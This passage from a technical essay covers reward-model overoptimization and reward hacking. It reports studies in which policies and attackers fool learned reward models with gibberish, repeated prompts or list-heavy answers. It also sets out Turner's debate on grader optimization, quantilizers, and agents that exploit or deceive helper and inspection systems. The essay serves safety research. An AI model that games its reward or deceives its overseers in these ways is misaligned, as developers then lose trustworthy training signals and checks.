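Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Each of their ensembles had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, they saw no overoptimization when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized variance among the scores, but averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score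 or the variance penalty delayed overoptimization, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

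Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, the win rate over the starting policy was 90% with such an ensemble, 87.3% with one whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single model.

Several exploits worked even against the more varied ensembles. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the policy's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but poorly for inputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong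 direction.

The limit is easy to calculate if each of k models has errors with standard deviation σ and any two models' errors have a correlation of c. The standard deviation of the average error is

σ · √(c + (1 − c)/k)

If each model's error has standard deviation σ and the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 0.77σ, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.71σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for policies. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained against it approaches the policy that is best for the biased average.

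Designers may use less varied ensembles to save compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three scoring layers, which performed about as well as three separate reward models. But the three scores depend on the same internal features, so an error in those features would probably affect all three.

### Training against an attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a version of the 2016 adversarial reward agent that needs no human labels. Their attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. As long as the target's score for a response y exceeds its average for ordinary responses, the attacker earns

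r_target(y) − λ · r_second(y)

The researchers chose λ from values between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most by finding text that the second model strongly dislikes. They counted an attack as successful if the target preferred the attacker's response to another and a judge disagreed.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Example of what the target accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
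| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | The prompt repeated |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | Text without punctuation |

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary responses to the same prompts and marked the ordinary responses as preferred. They added these pairs to the training data and retrained the model from scratch, then attacked the new model and repeated the process.

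Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. The best quality that a policy reached rose only slightly, at least in a simulation where the true reward was known, so the repair mostly delayed the decline. The repair also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 processor-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, which the researchers suspected was because the attacks were too similar to one another.

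Bukharin and colleagues attacked the repaired models again, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. But it was the same kind of attack that had supplied the training data. Many defenses for image classifiers passed such tests and then failed against an attack designed for them. The attacker also gets little reward for exploiting an error that both reward models make, so those errors can remain. Zhang and colleagues point out that this attacker writes only readable text, whereas their own attack can use gibberish and doesn't need a second model.

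In these experiments, disagreement between reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for the attacker's responses, but only −0.05 for ordinary responses. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding bad outliers, but penalizing it throughout training may mostly add noise.

### Pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the pessimism principle from offline reinforcement learning to choosing among a language model's responses. The idea rests on a lower bound on the true reward. Suppose ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the original policy's outputs. For a new policy π and an original policy ρ,

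true average reward ≥ predicted average reward − ε · √C, where C = E[π(y)/ρ(y)], with y drawn from π

C is 1 if the policy hasn't changed. If the new policy always writes one response that originally had a probability of 1 in 10,000, C is 10,000. The bound then subtracts 100ε, because the reward model could be wrong by 100ε on that response and still have a typical error of ε.

The same reasoning shows why best-of-n eventually fails. Ignoring constants, the gap between its result and a good policy's is guaranteed to be at most about C/n + ε√n, where C now describes how hard the good policy's responses are to find. As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises. If rewards run from 0 to 1, C is 10 and ε is 0.01, this bound is lowest when n is about 160, at about 0.19. When n is 10,000, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't be larger than 1 anyway.

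Their alternative samples each response with probability

ρ(y) · max(0, r(y) − λ) / β

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's probability for a response grows exponentially with its score, but here it grows only linearly. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as it was originally. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with the same β could make a response up to 22,000 times as likely. Drawing more samples doesn't loosen the new limit, so the method's guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

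The limit also restricts excellent responses. If an excellent answer originally had a probability of one in a million, its probability can rise to at most about 1 in 90,000. The policy would almost never give that answer, even if the reward model had scored it correctly.

In some of the experiments, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage changes in its accuracy, each with a margin of error of about 1.

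| Reward model's parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a drop in performance with the weakest reward model and reduced performance little or not at all with the strongest. The comparison is somewhat biased toward pessimism, because the researchers tuned β for each case but kept n at 8,192. A smaller n would probably have prevented some of the drop too.

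### Replacing the learned score with a checker

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model without any neural reward model for the reasoning tasks. Instead, a program compared final answers with known ones and ran code against tests. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because its engineers had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

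With these rewards, the company trained its first version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek still used learned rewards for general requests. It trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and another for safety. To limit length bias, it kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one training run against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell.

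The final stage raised the model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 62.1% to 87.6%, with only small gains in mathematics. Much of the improvement in win rate probably came from the learned rewards, though another model judged the AlpacaEval answers and the stage also used checkable rewards. Karpathy doubted that training against a model judge could work for even 100 steps. DeepSeek's 400 steps show that training on a careful mixture of rewards can go further, but the company still limited its use of the learned reward to a short period.

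### The return to learned judges

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes that checkable rewards fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks. It describes using rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks, including writing and following complex instructions. Researchers have trained models with up to 235 billion parameters on criteria written by experts. Some also use rubrics in mathematics to penalize bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

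A rubric replaces one vague judgment with several narrow ones, but a model usually still decides whether a response meets each criterion. For example, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains research agents with scores from a 235-billion-parameter judge. The rubric can also become a fixed target. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model writes three to five weighted criteria for each prompt before training, and they never change afterward.

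Other researchers try to make the judge more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before using it to train a policy. Several stronger models grade sample responses, and the judge earns reward for matching their median grade on each criterion. The median removes one model's mistake but keeps any mistake that most of the models share, as in an ensemble.

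More training doesn't always raise the learned score itself. In *Autorubric*'s small run, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. In overoptimization the learned score usually keeps rising, so the decline may have come from unstable training instead. But reward hacking is still a problem for rubric rewards, and both *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) try to reduce it.

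DeepSeek's adoption of a rubric-guided reward model in 2026 is part of the same trend. Most of the other evidence comes from research papers, so it is unclear how much other leading companies now rely on learned judges in training.

### Whether larger reward models are harder to exploit

Larger reward models usually tolerate more optimization before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found this in controlled comparisons. The best-of-8,192 results follow the same pattern, though those four reward models also differed in training data. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs also held up better under a stronger judge.

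Making a reward model larger has given much less protection against a deliberate search for adversarial inputs. Bukharin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter attacker fooled a 340-billion-parameter reward model. It succeeded less often than against the 27-billion-parameter model, but this is weak evidence that size helped, because the targets came from different families and the human judges saw only 50 samples per method. Progress in training hasn't solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answers on a reward model that led a current benchmark.

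Reward models have therefore become better targets for limited optimization, but there is little sign that their adversarial inputs are gone. Running the same attack on several generations and sizes of one model family would show more clearly whether those inputs are becoming harder to find.

### Which of the 2016 proposals practice took up

Of the five 2016 proposals that bear most directly on learned rewards, developers have mainly adopted the cheap ones.

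| Proposal | Modern form | How far practice adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward pretraining | A reward model or rubric fixed before the policy trains | Standard |
| Multiple rewards | Ensembles, or separate rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety | Common |
| Reward capping | Pass-or-fail checks and rubric scores with a maximum | Common, mostly as a side effect |
| Counterexample resistance | Retraining on successful attacks | Mainly research |
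| Adversarial reward functions | A policy trained to attack the reward model | Mainly research |

Reward pretraining is the most widely used of the five. Developers accept a static target because a frozen reward model is simple and cheap, and they compensate with KL penalties, short training runs and occasional retraining.

Bukharin and colleagues' attacker, an adversarial reward agent, started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as the policies that later benefited from its attacks. It was easier to build than the inventors of such agents had expected, because they thought one would have to be more powerful than the system it checked.

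## What the argument implies for values an agent has learned

Ensembles, fresh labels and the other repairs all protect a score that lies outside the policy. But a trained agent may also develop goals, stored in its weights, and use them to choose what to do. The agent learns those goals from limited experience, just as a reward model learns from limited data. Researchers disagree about whether the goals will therefore fail in the same way. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that they need not, partly in work with Garrett Baker, and several other researchers replied.

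### Two designs for an agent that makes diamonds

Turner's standard example is an AI system meant to make as many diamonds as possible. One way to design it is to have an actor that proposes plans and a grader, fitted to data, that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The agent carries out the plan with the highest score:

p* = the plan p that maximizes G(p)

where G is the grader. Turner calls this grader optimization. The grader doesn't have to be a device that the agent could tamper with. It could be a purely hypothetical question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan if he thought about it for a while.

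In the alternative design, the agent has learned many small influences on its decisions, which Turner calls shards. One might be "if a plan can easily include more diamonds, change it so that it does." Shards affect which plans the agent thinks of, how it alters them and when it stops thinking. Turner sketched such an agent in rough code. It starts from a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement.

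Both agents predict how many diamonds each plan will yield and compare the predictions, but Turner distinguishes them by what they are ultimately trying to do. An agent that thinks of five plans and picks the one that seems likely to yield the most diamonds is not a grader optimizer, because it uses the prediction as a means of getting diamonds. A grader optimizer's main or only goal is a high prediction, so it would accept a plan whose only effect was to cause a falsely high prediction.

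### The pessimistic case

An agent with learned values will overrate some plans, and if it compares many plans, it will tend to choose an overrated one. The highest of many estimates is usually too high, an effect statisticians and economists call the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the diamond agent can take 10 actions at each of 20 steps, which gives 10^20 possible plans. Suppose also that 1 plan in 10^15 would trick the agent into predicting a fantastic number of diamonds. If the agent compares 1,000 plans chosen at random, it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of encountering such a plan. If it compares every plan, it encounters 100,000 of them and picks one. A capable planner looks for features that raise the score and favors plans that have them, rather than choosing at random, so it could find a misleading plan long before it had checked every plan.

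Turner accepts this argument for grader optimizers and considered how several graders might fail. If the grader is a group of people who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan, some sequence of actions would probably impair or manipulate them until they wrote down a huge number. If it is a program that predicts the world 100 years ahead and counts the diamonds, the agent could arrange for the diamonds to exist only on that date, or choose a plan for which the prediction is badly wrong. A grader with a humanlike concept of a diamond might respond more strongly to some other object than to any real diamond.

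The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the first example. He said that if he were the grader, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants, then refuse to look at any plan he still couldn't assess safely. Turner answered that this whole procedure still turns plans into scores, and that the agent will exploit it unless it is robust to every plan.

Turner thought that simpler goals wouldn't make a grader safer. A superintelligent agent that could search over real-world plans would, in his view, exploit even a grader for planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe. He concluded that the problem came from the design, not the complexity of human values. He was less worried about an agent that chooses from a handful of simple actions and seeks approval for each. But if an action could be three paragraphs of English, he expected a capable agent to find seriously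 adversarial actions.

### Why Turner expects learned values to behave differently

Turner compares two people obsessed with diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. He expects both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An agent aiming for high evaluations of diamonds would not, although its goal might sound just as close to the designers' goal.

Turner also asks what would happen if a diamond-making agent lost one of its shards, such as the one that adds diamonds to a plan when this is easy. The agent would stop improving its plans in that way, but it would have no new reason to fill the world with something other than diamonds. In a grader optimizer, by contrast, a large error in rating a single plan can determine everything the agent does. He therefore thinks an agent's values can be imperfect without being dangerous, whereas a grader has to withstand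 a search for its worst mistakes.

His other main argument concerns agents that can reflect on their own thinking. Suppose the diamond agent considers searching through every possible plan for the one with the highest predicted yield. It knows that some of its predictions are wrong and that such a search would find them. If it expects a 99.9% chance of ending up with a worthless plan and a 0.1% chance of one that yields 100 million diamonds, the search is worth 100,000 diamonds on average. Improving its manufacturing methods might reliably yield a million, so an agent that wants diamonds should reject the search.

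Charles Foster, who commented on drafts of Turner's essays, observed that an exhaustive planner evaluates the consequences of carrying out each plan, but never the consequences of choosing plans in this way.

This defense depends on how well the agent understands its own weaknesses. The agent also learned to judge its reliability from limited experience, so it could be confident in exactly the predictions that are wrong. Turner agrees that such an agent can make serious mistakes. He claims only that it won't search for them, so they should be much rarer than under grader optimization.

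Turner also grants that one value can lead an agent to misjudge how well a plan serves another. A person who wants a gold laptop might dwell on how the purchase would stimulate the economy, so that it seems to serve their concern for other people. He expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such internal conflicts, but he offers no experiment that shows this.

### Reward as a cause and as a goal

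Turner's view of values rests on the claim that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming its goal. In the REINFORCE formula, the reward determines how much an output's probability changes. The formula doesn't require the policy to represent the reward, predict it or try to increase it. If developers reward an agent for touching diamonds, it may learn to seek diamonds and have no interest in the reward.

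On this view, developers don't need a reward function that is accurate for every plan an agent could imagine. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural." His much simpler starting proposal was to take a pretrained model and reward it when it collects diamonds. The rewards would then have to teach the right goal in the situations that come up in training. This requirement is weaker but still demanding, since policies have reached badly overrated outputs during ordinary training.

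The claim is also compatible with some agents pursuing reward. An agent that works out what its grader likes could earn more reward than one that follows habits, particularly if the grader differs from task to task. Training might then favor the first agent. Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically produce agents that pursue it, but doesn't show that such agents are unlikely.

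### Whether any useful planner contains a grader

Several critics replied that an agent can't plan well without something like a grader. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the point about Turner's own code, which generates changes to a plan, scores each by predicted diamonds and keeps the improvements. This looked to Shah like an ordinary planner that optimizes a score, and he asked what would have to change to make it a grader optimizer.

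Turner answered that the proposals would change. A businessperson and an animal-welfare activist think of different plans, as well as judging plans differently, because each has spent years learning what works for their own aims. An agent that had been rewarded for making diamonds would tend to think of better ways to make them, while one that had been rewarded for raising a diamond grader's output would think of studying how the grader works.

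Shah accepted that the agents' histories would lead to different proposals. But he said the argument should then be about how each agent came to have its history, and Turner had mostly compared the finished agents. This objection is strong because, if safety depends on what an agent has learned to propose, designers can't determine whether it is safe just by knowing that it is value-driven.

Shah also doubted that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safer. The process that generates those plans has already done most of the selecting. Three plans picked at random from the 10^20 in the example would almost certainly be harmless, but a very capable planner's three best ideas might not be.

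Another critic accepted that planning against a learned score could be dangerous but expected people to build such systems anyway, because planning is useful. In this critic's view, researchers would then need a way to get its benefits safely. Turner said he had no objection to planning itself, but he thought that making the agent pursue the grader's output created a needless and extremely hard problem. He did not claim to have removed the other risks, and wrote that a superintelligent agent with bad values would still kill people.

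### Who decides what counts as an error

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, argued that Turner's agent only appears to be free of the conflict between actor and grader. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and the agent learns to want them too, but their concepts of a diamond differ. The agent may then find something that fits its own concept and not the designer's. The designer would see this as exploiting an error, but by the agent's standard it is an ingenious way to make diamonds.

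Reflection doesn't help here, because the agent avoids inputs that would fool it by its own standards, and it has no reason to think this is one of them. Byrnes also thought Turner's criticism applied mainly to simple, fixed graders. A grader that compared each plan with a billion remembered examples could lose a few of them and still work almost as well, as could an agent that lost one of its shards.

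After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added that an agent can use a grader without being a grader optimizer. This settles what "grader optimizer" means, but the agent's concept still differs from the designer's.

Turner regards that gap as a separate problem from the optimizer's curse. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks that he would overrate. An agent that wants something people don't want may still be very dangerous, because it may take resources that people need. Turner thinks this danger comes from the agent having the wrong goal and has little to do with adversarial inputs.

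Shah gave an example in which the two problems are hard to tell apart. A diamond-making agent thinks of a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving would be enormous, so it must work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency is also, in effect, a search for weak points in its concept of a diamond. Turner replied that this agent wants to avoid errors in the concept, whereas a grader optimizer seeks them out. Shah thought this difference depended on whether an agent reflects on its own standards, which an agent of either design might or might not do.

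### Getting the right values into the agent

Shah's broadest objection was that both designs must start by giving the agent the right goal. Any very capable agent strongly selects actions that serve its goal, which can lead to bad outcomes if the goal is slightly wrong. An agent with a grader may trick it, and an agent with learned values may have learned the wrong ones. Turner had described the first danger in detail, but Shah said a fair comparison had to include both.

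He gave two ways training a diamond agent might go wrong. The developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for producing them, so that it learns to value the pictures. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks. That value would lead it to diamonds throughout training, but it might later cover the universe in clear quartz. Both agents competently pursue what they learned to value, without tricking a grader.

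Turner replied that values don't have to be exactly right. People love their families without a perfect definition of love, and he saw no single correct set of influences that an agent would need to match. Shah agreed that small differences can be harmless, but he thought the same was true of graders, which only have to be robust enough that the particular agent can't exploit them.

One participant defended Turner by arguing that, with either design, the goal developers try to instill may differ from what they want, but grader optimization adds a second gap, between wanting diamonds and wanting a high evaluation of diamonds. Shah answered that the sizes of the gaps matter more than their number. He also expected similar methods to help with both designs, since people who can reliably evaluate an agent's behavior are better able to teach it the right values.

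Turner claimed less about the stability of learned values than some critics supposed. One reader worried that slightly strengthening one value could suddenly make a terrible plan attractive. Turner agreed that such sudden shifts would happen, called them a key source of danger, and wanted to find out which changes cause them.

### Whether reflection leads back to maximization

A further objection is that reflective agents may revise their values as they become more capable. People sometimes study their own motives, decide what those motives have in common and pursue that deliberately. Someone who is kind in many small ways might conclude that they value happiness, adopt an extreme version of utilitarianism and override some of the kindness they started with.

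The diamond agent could similarly study its many influences, summarize them as a single goal and set out to maximize that goal. The summary would be another learned function with errors, and the agent would be optimizing against it. Turner responded to a similar worry by arguing that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become "smarter" in a way that led it to deceive itself. This response works if the agent notices that the summary has left something out, but an agent that sincerely accepts the summary would have no such warning.

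Wei Dai asked how much searching an agent must do to be useful. An AI system as capable as a society might have to consider as many ideas as a society does. Individual people consider far fewer, and their thinking still leads some of them into cults. Turner attributed most such cases to ideas that other people had designed to be persuasive, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

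Dai also worried that an agent that doesn't maximize would lose in competition with one that does. Turner thought the opposite, because a maximizer has to spend effort defending its evaluations against its own search.

### When a system has reason to exploit a helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers the same question from the developers' side. It distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that developers use to train or check it. The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. The ratings below are the paper's subjective judgments.

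| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Assists people who supply the reward | Medium | High | High |
| Learns from demonstrations, with no reward | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

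The incentive to fool the helper is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal, because fooling it is then one way to do well in training. A diamond agent that only imitates expert diamond makers has no such incentive, though it can't become much better than the experts. Its worst likely failure is copying the particular examples too closely.

A helper that only inspects the agent can still come under some pressure if developers restart a training run whenever an inspection goes badly, because they are then selecting for agents that pass. An agent with long-term goals and an understanding of its situation might have reason to deceive the helper even in a single final inspection, but it would have to succeed without trial and error and perhaps without knowing what the test was.

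A system that consults copies of itself resembles Turner's reflective agent. Because it aims for a correct answer, it has reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. But it also has a lot of information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could cause errors throughout the rest of the work.

The paper partly supports Turner because it treats errors in the main system as less of a concern than errors in its helpers. If the main system has good goals, it may be able to repair its own weaknesses. The paper gives a 20% probability that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they will afterward, and 35% that they never will. It therefore favors work on alignment methods that can tolerate vulnerable helpers.

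### Quantilizers

Designers could also keep the grader and limit how hard the agent optimizes against it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, the quantilizer. The designers choose a base distribution γ over plans, such as the plans a human engineer might propose, and a fraction q, such as 1%. The quantilizer then picks a plan at random from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution.

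A plan in that top group becomes 1/q times as likely as it was originally, and every other plan gets a probability of zero. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely. It follows that for any cost c that is never negative,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average cost under γ

The designers don't need to know what the cost is or how to detect it. Suppose 1 in a million of the engineer's plans would cause a disaster, and the grader wrongly gives all of these the highest scores. With q at 1%, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000, however capable the planner is. With q at 1 in a million, the bound rises to 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing plans achieves a higher average score while giving the same guarantee for every possible cost.

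Best-of-n satisfies the same inequality with n in place of 1/q, because a plan's chance of appearing among n draws is at most n times its original probability. A quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats when q is 1%.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision can add up to about 10% over 1,000 decisions. If the agent quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately, with q at 10%, some complete plans could become 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

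As with pessimistic sampling, the limit applies to excellent plans too. With q at 1%, even a brilliant way to make diamonds becomes at most 100 times as likely.

Turner objected that nobody had said which base distribution γ and threshold to use. If γ gives every possible sequence of actions the same probability, few of the top-scoring plans might really make diamonds, and some might make plenty of them by first building a dangerous superintelligence. Human plans are a safer starting point, but the quantilizer then reproduces people's mistakes and can improve on their work only to a limited extent.

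### What experiments on current systems can tell us

There seems to be no experiment that directly compares the two designs. Tian and colleagues' planners are the closest thing to grader optimizers, and they did worse in the wall task when they searched for longer. This result supports the case against heavy search, but it doesn't test Turner's proposed alternative because the planners couldn't reflect on their own errors.

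The Go program KataGo is a more mixed case. It chooses moves by combining search with a neural network's evaluation of positions, and it plays at a superhuman level. A planner that relies on a learned evaluation can therefore work extremely well, at least where the rules are exact and millions of finished games can correct the evaluation. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an opponent that researchers trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move.

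KataGo's own search had evidently not led it into these errors often enough to stop it from becoming superhuman. That fits Turner's distinction between stumbling on a mistake and looking for one. It also shows that others can still easily fool an agent that isn't trying to fool itself.

The most relevant result for language models comes from Marks and colleagues, who deliberately gave a model something like a grader optimizer's goal. Ordinary reward hacking is harder to interpret. For example, Zhao and colleagues' policy answered almost every question with "Thought Process:". It may have been trying to satisfy the judge, or it may just have picked up a habit that training had rewarded, and its answers would have looked the same either way.
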